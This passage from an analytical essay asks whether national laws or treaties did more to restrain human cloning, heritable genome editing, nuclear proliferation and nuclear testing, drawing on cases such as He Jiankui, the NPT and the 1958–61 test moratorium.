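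Cloning was even harder when Clonaid was active. Scientists did not achieve even research cloning with human cells until 2013, when a team in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned embryos.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Cloning also fails most of the time in other animals, yet companies sell cloned dogs and cats, and polo players in Argentina ride cloned horses. These businesses improved their methods through repeated attempts, many of which failed. Nobody can openly do that with women. It would take a large supply of eggs, a staffed fertility clinic and dozens of surrogates, all of which licensing authorities and professional bodies can regulate. National laws may therefore have mattered more by keeping competent clinics from practising until they could clone a human than by deterring groups like Clonaid, which could not have succeeded anyway.

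Professional norms helped too. Even scholars who defend cloning on grounds of reproductive freedom mostly agree that attempting it now would be unethical because of the risks to mother and child. A doctor who tried it would risk losing colleagues and a licence as well as breaking the law. The effect of the norm is hard to separate from that of the law, since many legislators were writing down what most doctors already believed.

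Demand for human cloning seems to have been small, although Clonaid claimed to have a list of couples ready to have a cloned child and Tobin expected tens of millions of infertile couples to welcome the technique. Most infertile couples can have a child by ordinary IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. Governments had even less reason to want clones, who take as long as anyone else to grow up and give a country nothing it could use against a rival.

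National laws worked for cloning, but under very easy conditions. Few people wanted to break them, those who did had little chance of success, and no government stood to gain. As the calculation with twenty capable states showed, compliance is weak evidence that a rule works if almost nobody would have acted without it. Heritable genome editing is a harder test because it is easier to do and more people want it.

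### The gene-edited children of 2018

*Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. Scientists can also edit embryos for research without implanting them, which many writers call *germline editing*.

The usual tool for heritable editing is CRISPR, which can cut DNA at a chosen point. In principle, a laboratory can inject it into an egg along with the sperm during IVF. IVF already accounts for 2.6% of American births, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Cloning has no comparable base of clinics and patients. Lucas Harrington, a biotechnology entrepreneur, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars.

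In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. The father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene CCR5, whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned him. CRISPR, the editing tool he used, can cause unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and doctors already had safer ways to stop a father from passing on HIV.

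China's ethical guidelines had prohibited what He did since 2003, as Zou, Li and Tao (2025) describe in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. But there was no specific criminal charge for breaking them, and the penalties for breaching such administrative rules were often only a warning or public criticism. China relied on ethics committees inside each institution to check experiments. Their members often had other jobs in the same institution and no training for the role, and in He's case the committee did not follow the rules.

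In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. It convicted him of practising medicine without a licence because China had no law against making edited babies. In 2020 legislators added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the Civil Code and made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime. The government also set up a national ethics committee for science, and in 2024 its medical subcommittee declared all clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. But Zou and colleagues see a friendlier tone towards innovation in the 2024 guidelines, which set out the conditions under which such research could begin.

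A treaty would probably not have stopped He Jiankui. The Chinese government would have carried it out through the same ministries and weak committees, and foreign inspectors would have had trouble spotting a few edited embryos among the thousands that fertility clinics handle. A treaty that required its members to make heritable editing a crime might have helped, since China would then have had a real penalty in place before 2018. China passed such a law without a treaty two years later, after the children were born.

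A Russian case shows more effective national control. Denis Rebrikov, a scientist in Moscow, publicly proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. According to Zou and colleagues, he has not done so because the Russian authorities have not approved it. Rebrikov wanted to proceed and apparently had the skill, so his case is better evidence that a national rule works than the lack of attempts in countries where nobody wanted to try.

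### How widely countries prohibit it

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), the survey of 106 countries mentioned earlier, is the most thorough count of national rules. For the 96 countries with relevant documents, it classifies policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo separately from policy on laboratory research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the survey's co-authors, counts 126 documents and breaks the results down further.

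| Policy in the 96 countries | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing for laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on the question | 18 | 56 |

No country explicitly permits heritable editing, and of the 78 with a policy on it, 96% prohibit it. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, the treaty that the cloning protocol supplements, accounts for some of these bans. It prohibits heritable editing and binds 29 European countries. Britain, Germany, China and the United States are not among them, so their bans rest on national rules alone.

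The figures don't measure how well any of these rules work. The researchers classified the documents by their content, and three of them told a critic that they had not tried to predict how courts or legislatures might change existing policies (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, *Response to Levrier*, 2021). A prohibition in their table may be only a guideline, and China's 2003 guidelines show how little effect a guideline can have. Roughly half the world's countries either fell outside the survey or had no relevant document. A country without a policy matters more here than it would for nuclear weapons, because a company can bring the technology with it.

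In the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, the center's director, Marcy Darnovsky, concluded that with so many countries in agreement "a global agreement could be within reach". But *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021), a legal review, predicts that nations will diverge if the procedure proves safe and effective, although it accepts that they all now agree heritable editing should not proceed.

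Which prediction is right depends on why countries prohibit heritable editing. A government that considers it wrong in itself will keep its ban when the technique improves, but a ban based on safety is in effect a pause. Recent changes in wording suggest that safety is a large part of the reason. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted" in its guidelines. China's 2024 guidelines allow clinical research once scientists have resolved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. South Africa's health department published guidelines in 2024 that Zou and colleagues find more encouraging than those of other countries.

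Prominent scientists have proposed coordinating the pause without a treaty. In 2019, after He's announcement, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium in which each country would voluntarily commit to approving no births of gene-edited children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Afterwards a country could set its own policy, but only after giving public notice and consulting other countries. Countries never formally adopted the plan, and the five years have passed. In May 2025, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

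### Companies in search of a country

The safety objection to editing embryos is getting weaker. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports on two studies that used *base editing*, a form of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. The older method sometimes caused large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist in California who took no part in the studies, said that six years ago she had thought editing embryos was "a non-starter" but that the new work "restores the possibility". Scientists told Hunt that major obstacles remain before anyone can safely edit an embryo meant for a pregnancy.

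Investors have put about $30 million into Preventive, a San Francisco company that Harrington co-founded, according to Business Standard (2025), which lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the company's backers. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society reported that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. The company says it will not begin human trials until it has established that the procedure is safe.

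Such a trial would be illegal in the United States. Nobody may run one without FDA approval, and Congress bars the FDA from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban could lapse, because it is a clause in a spending law that Congress has to renew every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of a draft, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later.

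Preventive has therefore looked abroad. Katherine Long, a Journal reporter, told the broadcaster KQED that the places it was considering might include the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. It isn't clear whether that includes using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Editing embryos in a laboratory is legal in several countries, including much of the United States if it is privately funded, but in 2020 Baylis and colleagues found no country that explicitly permitted a pregnancy. Preventive would need the Emirates to approve one, or at least not to forbid it.

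A second company, Bootstrap Bio of California, had similar plans. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) reported that it was raising money to work on editing embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, citing Bloomberg, says the company may have intended to start trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it could perhaps avoid American regulation. NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* reports that Bootstrap Bio's chief executive, Chase Denecke, has said publicly that he wants to improve people's lives and not just prevent disease.

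Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025 without ever getting to Honduras. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company with similar aims, closed too. A WIRED article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics, which is testing editing tools on donated embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the American ban. Preventive has instead been exploring ways to work outside the ban.

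As of October 2026, nobody has confirmed the birth of an edited child since He's experiments. So far, journalists have reported only plans and inquiries about moving such work abroad. But R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who has advised government agencies, told NPR that she is very worried about "genome-editing tourism", and experience with a closely related technique suggests she has reason to worry.

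In *three-person IVF*, doctors combine the parents' DNA with a donor's egg so that the mother does not pass on certain diseases carried outside the cell's nucleus. The clause that blocks edited embryos in the United States also blocks this technique. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, announced the birth of a boy by this method. He had done the transfer in Mexico, where no law stopped him. Britain had already chosen to allow the technique under licence. The Center for Genetics and Society, summarising an investigation by the health news site STAT, says that clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely. It adds that clinics have long promoted it for much more than preventing disease, without evidence that it works.

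### How much leakage matters

Patients can easily evade a national ban on a fertility treatment by travelling. A couple can spend two weeks at a foreign clinic and come home pregnant without any border official knowing. If editing costs a few thousand dollars on top of IVF, as Harrington expects, the price of a flight will deter few of the people who could afford the treatment. An editing company also needs only one country to let it in. Suppose thirty countries have fertility clinics and no ban, and each independently has a 5% chance of admitting such a company. The chance that at least one does is 79%. Cloning had the same legal gaps in 2007, but no clinic had a working procedure to sell.

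National bans would still be useful with leakage on this scale. Most of the danger is to the edited children and their descendants, so the harm grows with the number of births. If a thousand couples a year would use the technique at home but only fifty would go abroad for it, a ban at home prevents 95% of the births. A single birth abroad does not cause a catastrophe for everyone the way a single escaped pathogen might. However, anyone who thinks that no edited child should ever be born would conclude that the bans have already failed.

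The larger risk is political. If children edited abroad turn out healthy, couples at home will ask why they have to travel, and governments that banned the procedure as unsafe will have trouble answering. If a child is harmed, the bans will probably tighten, as China's did after 2018. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that he fears companies will rush, make a mistake and set the field back.

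A treaty would not automatically close the gap, because a country that wants income from foreign patients can decline to join, just as half the members of the Council of Europe had not ratified the cloning protocol after 18 years. A treaty would help more in countries that have no rule only because their parliaments have never considered one, since joining would give them a reason to pass a ban before a company arrived.

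National law can also cover what citizens do abroad, though it usually doesn't. Preventive's founders are in the United States, and so is much of the expertise it would take abroad. A country whose scientists had never edited an embryo could host the first clinic by admitting the company, so counting only countries with their own capable scientists would leave it out. But because the clinic would depend on people and expertise from the United States, the US government would have some power over it. Congress could forbid Americans to perform or finance heritable editing anywhere in the world, much as Italy in 2024 made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate mother abroad. Prosecutors would struggle to catch individual couples, but a company with well-known investors and a laboratory in San Francisco would find such a law much harder to evade.

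## Was a treaty needed to slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although more than thirty have explored the idea. Kennedy was describing a fear, so the difference between 25 and nine is a poor measure of what efforts to stop the spread achieved. But nuclear weapons give a government power over its rivals, which human cloning does not, and it is hard to believe that the rest of those thirty governments simply lost interest.

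One explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Another is the policies of individual governments, above all the United States, which protected its allies, threatened to cut off aid and controlled exports.

### What the treaty requires

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify as nuclear-weapon states. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

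The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other countries make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire them and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to nuclear power and can expect help with it. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Many of the countries without weapons thought this was a bad bargain. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes Argentina's criticism that the treaty meant "the disarmament of the disarmed".

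The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body with close ties to the United Nations, carries out the inspections, known as *safeguards*. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, then records every movement. Inspectors check these records against their own measurements, seals and cameras. They look for the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

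An audit of this kind covers only what the state has declared. In the 1980s Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency produced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit some undeclared places. One contributor to Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* credits the idea with making inspections under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal much more effective.

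The treaty sets no penalty for a breach. If the agency's board of 35 governments finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

A member can withdraw by giving three months' notice and explaining which "extraordinary events" have, in its own judgment, endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011), the country objected to an American and South Korean military exercise and to the IAEA's demand for special inspections. It suspended its notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave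 the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. The other members have never settled whether that was lawful. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes it.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is true, but it makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was. North Korea ran a reactor and separated some plutonium from its fuel while it was a member, and then left the treaty.

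### Why a willing abstainer gains from it

The treaty is most useful to a government that would rather not have nuclear weapons but would build them if its neighbour did, as in the assurance game. Suppose such a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its neighbour is abstaining. Inspectors who would catch a secret programme 80% of the time visit the neighbour and find nothing. Because an abstaining neighbour would always get a clean report and a cheating one would get it 20% of the time, the chance that the neighbour is abstaining rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77%. That is enough for the government to abstain in both versions of the earlier example, where a state had to be more than 50% sure of its rival, or 75% sure if being left behind was especially bad. If the neighbour had only passed a law against nuclear weapons, there would have been no inspection to provide this reassurance.

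If states abstain because they expect others to, then each violation should make the next one more likely. Kaplow (2014) tested this with data on violations of the *non-proliferation regime* (the treaty, its inspections and related rules) and found strong evidence that the regime's record affects whether states comply later. An enforcer may therefore prefer to keep a violation secret. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* examines American decisions about whether to publicise nuclear violations, and argues that exposure can backfire by making other states doubt that anyone is complying.

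States can also get this assurance on a smaller scale. Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear plants outside full international inspection, and in 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's. Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995, and Brazil not until 1998. Their arrangement was itself a treaty, but it needed only two members. It was also an easier case than most, because neither country had much to fear. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

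### Who joined late, and who stayed out

The NPT took effect with 43 members, including three of the five nuclear-weapon states. Several of the most important countries joined more than twenty years later.

| Country | Joined | Its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| France, China | 1992 | Kept, as nuclear-weapon states |
| South Africa | 1991 | Dismantled before joining |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | 1993–94 | Soviet warheads on their territory, all sent to Russia by 1996 |
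| India, Pakistan, Israel | Never | Built outside the treaty |
| North Korea | 1985; announced withdrawal in 2003 | Tested from 2006 |

South Africa's entry strengthened the regime most clearly. It had secretly built six bombs, took them apart around 1990, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the bombs in 1993. Inspectors then checked its records to confirm that no uranium was missing. The treaty did not cause South Africa to disarm; the end of the war in neighbouring Angola and the approaching end of white rule mattered more. But without inspectors, South Africa would have had trouble convincing anyone that it had hidden nothing.

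After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear warheads on their territory instead of becoming nuclear powers, though it is uncertain whether any of them could have kept the warheads working. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia assured Ukraine in writing in 1994 that they would respect its borders. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 have made that look like a poor exchange, including to other governments.

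France and China gave up no weapons when they joined the treaty, but they made a promise about exports. France had announced in 1968 that it would behave as though it were a member, but in the 1970s it agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The sales would have been under safeguards, so France could argue that it was keeping its word. American pressure ended both deals. American officials believed that China had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, which would have been unlawful if China had been a member. Even after China joined, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges in the mid-1990s. Joining also did not limit China's own arsenal, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at 600 warheads or more by January 2025.

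Under the treaty's 1967 cut-off, the five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them, but a country that built a bomb later could not join as a nuclear power. India, which first tested a bomb in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. This rule removes one reason to rush for a bomb, because building one no longer makes a country a recognised nuclear power. But the treaty does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, and IAEA inspectors may not enter their military plants.

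### The case that national power did the work

The national measures that may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons mostly restrain other countries, while the country imposing them keeps its own arsenal. This differs from a ban on cloning, which restrains the country that passes it.

Military alliances are the oldest of these measures. Japan, West Germany and South Korea could all have built bombs, and each had an American promise of protection instead. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) studies all three and finds that alliances deserve less credit than they usually get. An American guarantee was better at keeping an ally from starting a weapons programme than at ending one, and it was more convincing when American troops were in the country. Once an ally had started, its economic and technological dependence on the United States did more than anything else to stop it.

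Congress used that dependence in amendments passed in 1976 and 1977, which barred most American aid to countries that traded in certain equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. American officials had already warned South Korea in the mid-1970s that a weapons programme would put its whole relationship with the United States at risk, and it backed down. Taiwan also backed down under American pressure in the late 1970s and again in 1988, when the United States made it shut down a research reactor. Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970 and South Korea in 1975, so joining the treaty had not been enough to end either country's pursuit of nuclear weapons.

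Whether a government enforces sanctions depends on what else it wants at the time. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. By the time it cut aid again in 1990, Pakistan could already build a bomb. A new president can also undo a predecessor's policy. A reviewer in an H-Diplo/ISSF scholarly roundtable on a book about American non-proliferation policy cites President Trump's reversal of the Iran deal as an example of how tempting this has become.

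Export controls are the closest nuclear counterpart to the parallel laws on cloning. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export law. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states and to countries that had accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. This was a *non-party measure*, meaning pressure that members of an agreement apply to states outside it.

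The group's informality made it easy to start, but it also let members make exceptions to the rules easily. In 2008 they exempted India from the 1992 rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. Private suppliers also evaded the rules. A network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought parts from companies in several countries and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

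### What the statistics can and cannot show

Members of the NPT have pursued nuclear weapons far less often than non-members, but that alone is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, because governments that did not want weapons were the most willing to sign. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 80 have little interest in a bomb and a 1% chance each of trying to build one. The other 20 are keen and have a 30% chance each. If 78 of the uninterested countries and only five of the keen ones sign a treaty, about 3% of members will try to build a bomb, compared with 27% of non-members. The treaty would look extremely effective even if it had not changed any country's behaviour.

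Researchers have struggled with this *selection problem*. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses thirteen quantitative studies of the treaty, which have conflicting results. It also discusses whether statistics can settle the matter.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate the NPT's effect from the wishes of the states that joined. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments. After accounting for this, they found that countries that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. As CSIS summarises their reasoning, the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which makes the consequences of cheating worse, and it also works through domestic politics. This method is better than simply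 comparing members with non-members, but a country's general willingness to join treaties may not show whether it wants nuclear weapons. For example, a country that readily signs treaties on trade or human rights may still want a bomb.

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions has deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made that threat believable, sanctions have failed to stop programmes that were already running. Suppose that ten governments consider building a bomb and the eight that depend on American trade and protection drop the idea. The other two are the best able to endure sanctions, so they carry on even after the United States imposes them. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find two failures and miss the eight governments that the threat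 had deterred.

Miller looked for those hidden successes by analysing countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiling a new list of American sanctions and studying South Korea and Taiwan in detail. The results support his argument that countries dependent on the United States were deterred from starting weapons programmes. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began such programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since. The timing helps his case, because dependent countries that had never wanted weapons should have been just as restrained before the threat of sanctions existed. But in the 1970s most countries also joined the NPT and the suppliers began coordinating their exports, so the dates alone can't show which change mattered most.

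*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two explanations. In its theory, the superpowers must work together to coerce some countries, but can do so only if most countries comply voluntarily in exchange for the treaty's benefits. Two superpowers can put heavy pressure on four or five governments at once, but probably not on thirty. The paper supports this theory with the history of the NPT's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. It concludes that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially.

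Such cooperation occurred in 1977, when the Soviet Union spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert and told the United States. Western governments pressed South Africa not to test, and no test took place. South Africa went on to build its bombs anyway, so the pressure achieved less than it seemed to at the time.

A later study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, tracked countries as they moved in either direction between having no programme, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. It found that the nonproliferation regime discourages countries from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. This fits well with Miller's finding about sanctions. Selection may partly explain why existing programmes persist, since a country that starts one despite the treaty, the inspections and the threat of sanctions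 is probably very determined.

### The regime in 2026

Members review the NPT every five years or so. Their latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

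United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the conference's failure to reach agreement did not change any country's legal duties. Iran is a more serious test of the treaty. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and before the attacks of June 2025 the agency estimated that the country held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed that month. The United States and Israel began a second air campaign on 28 February 2026, which President Trump said was meant to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Bombing may well have delayed an Iranian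 weapon, but it has left inspectors unable to confirm what is at those sites.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia proposed that both countries respect the old limits for another year, and at the May conference it was still urging the United States to consider this. Such a promise could preserve the caps but not the right to inspect. Inspectors had made no visits since 2020, while the treaty was still in force. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites SIPRI's count of 12,241 warheads in the nine nuclear-armed states in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian.

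Experts disagree about whether the nuclear powers' failure to disarm encourages other countries to arm. Nakamitsu said that nuclear powers that neglect their own promises are wrong to assume others will keep theirs. Scheinman (2021) describes a long-running disagreement between those who expect progress on arms control to influence other countries' nuclear choices and those who are less sure. The doubters have some historical support, since very few new countries acquired the bomb while the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Resentment has had more visible effects on the rest of the regime. Brazil, for instance, has cited the lack of disarmament in refusing the Additional Protocol.

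Fear of a neighbour or doubt about an ally seems more likely to push a country towards a bomb. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, by Sukin and Mukherjee, introduces essays on how growing arsenals, competition between the United States and China, and domestic politics are changing alliances and the risk of proliferation. For years, most South Koreans have told pollsters they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did. If American protection kept some allies from building nuclear weapons, an ally that stops believing in that protection has a reason to reconsider, and the treaty offers no replacement for it.

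### Could either have worked without the other?

South Korea and Taiwan are good evidence that the treaty needed national power behind it. Both had ratified it, both were interested in nuclear weapons, and both stopped under American pressure. Whether pressure could have worked without the treaty is harder to judge, because nearly all of it came after the treaty took effect in 1970. Without the treaty, the United States could still have threatened allies that relied on it for their defence, but it would have had to find out for itself what dozens of other countries were doing and negotiate with each of them separately.

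The treatment of countries inside and outside the treaty gives some idea of the difference membership makes. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Neither had joined the NPT, so the tests broke no promise under it. The Security Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions, and the United States lifted most of its own in 2001. Iran has never tested a weapon, but it was a member and had broken its safeguards agreement. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council imposed several rounds of binding sanctions on Iran, with Russia and China voting in favor.

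The comparison is imperfect, because India was too large to isolate easily and the United States wanted Pakistan's help after the attacks of September 2001. Still, Russia and China had little wish to enforce an American policy against Iran, and Iran's breach gave them a reason of their own to vote for sanctions. American law could cut off American aid and trade, but it could not have obliged every other member of the United Nations to do the same.

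## What happens when states stop nuclear tests by their own declarations?

From early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, France was the only country that tested nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had each declared that they would stop testing, though no treaty required it. Their moratorium is the closest historical precedent for a pause without a treaty, and it collapsed. Similar declarations made in the 1990s have lasted about three decades, so the lack of a treaty alone can't explain why the earlier moratorium failed.

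### Promises that did not match

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout from the tests frightened people around the world. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests and called on the other two countries to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans were about to start one, so it gave up little at first. The Soviet Union also reserved the right to resume testing if it saw a threat to its security, according to an American chronology in an archive run by ICAAD, a rights group.

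That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a country could test in secret. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tonnes of TNT, or about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb). The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958).

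The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rushed to test before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in the first week. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold off for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well. The moratorium survived this early breach because the United States chose not to resume testing even though it had a good excuse to.

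Over the next year the governments revised their declarations until each was promising something different.

| Country | Position by the end of 1959 | What would end its restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Will not test | Tests by "the Western Powers" |
| United States | Free to test, but not testing | Its own decision, announced in advance |
| Britain | Suspension extended to 31 December 1959, then continued in practice | Its own decision |
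| France | Preparing its first test | Not restrained without an agreement at Geneva |

The Soviet promise, reported in the New Zealand newspaper The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959), left the Soviet government free to test if the Western powers *resumed* testing. This was ambiguous about France, which was a Western power but had never begun testing. The Press' *French Bomb* (1959) reports that French officials responded the next day that the Soviet decision did not oblige them to cancel anything.

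### Did the French tests cause the collapse?

France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by 25 April 1961. Papers Past's *A-Test by France* reports that Moscow Radio called the fourth test a blow to the negotiations, but that the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not raise it. Three weeks later, according to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961), he threatened that the Soviet Union would walk out and resume testing if France or any other Western country tested again. He also accused the United States and Britain of encouraging the French and learning from their results. Both countries denied this.

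The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It did so before France tested again, which was the condition it had named in May. France's next test came in November. According to Time, the Soviet announcement still blamed both France's tests and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer.

American intelligence analysts explained the Soviet decision to resume testing without mentioning France. Their estimate, published as the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), describes growing pressure from Soviet military leaders for tests, most urgently those related to missile defence. It also gives a large role to Berlin, where the Soviet Union was trying to force the Western powers to accept a change in the city's status. Other shows of strength had failed to move them,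 and testing must have looked like a more forceful one. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided in late July, after many months of preparing the test sites in case they were needed.

The military pressure might not have been enough to restart Soviet testing without the crisis over Berlin. An earlier *Special National Intelligence Estimate* had judged that more tests would be useful to the Soviet Union, but that its existing weapons probably met its basic needs. According to *Time*, Khrushchev told two visiting British politicians that he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiating over Germany.

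The timing supports the American analysts' view that France played little part in the moratorium's collapse, although they had some reason to play down an ally's role. The Soviet Union tolerated French tests for eighteen months, then resumed its own at the height of the Berlin crisis. The French programme also posed little military threat. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) forecast that France would have only light bombers carrying basic fission bombs by 1962 or 1963. The United States had carried out nearly 200 tests before the moratorium and could have learned little from France's four.

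The Soviet Union would therefore probably have resumed testing even if France had never tested, and the French tests were more an excuse than a reason. The Nigerian trade union leader Lawrence Borha complained that the Soviet Union had supported Africans against the French tests in the Sahara and was now conducting its own, which suggests that the excuse persuaded few people.

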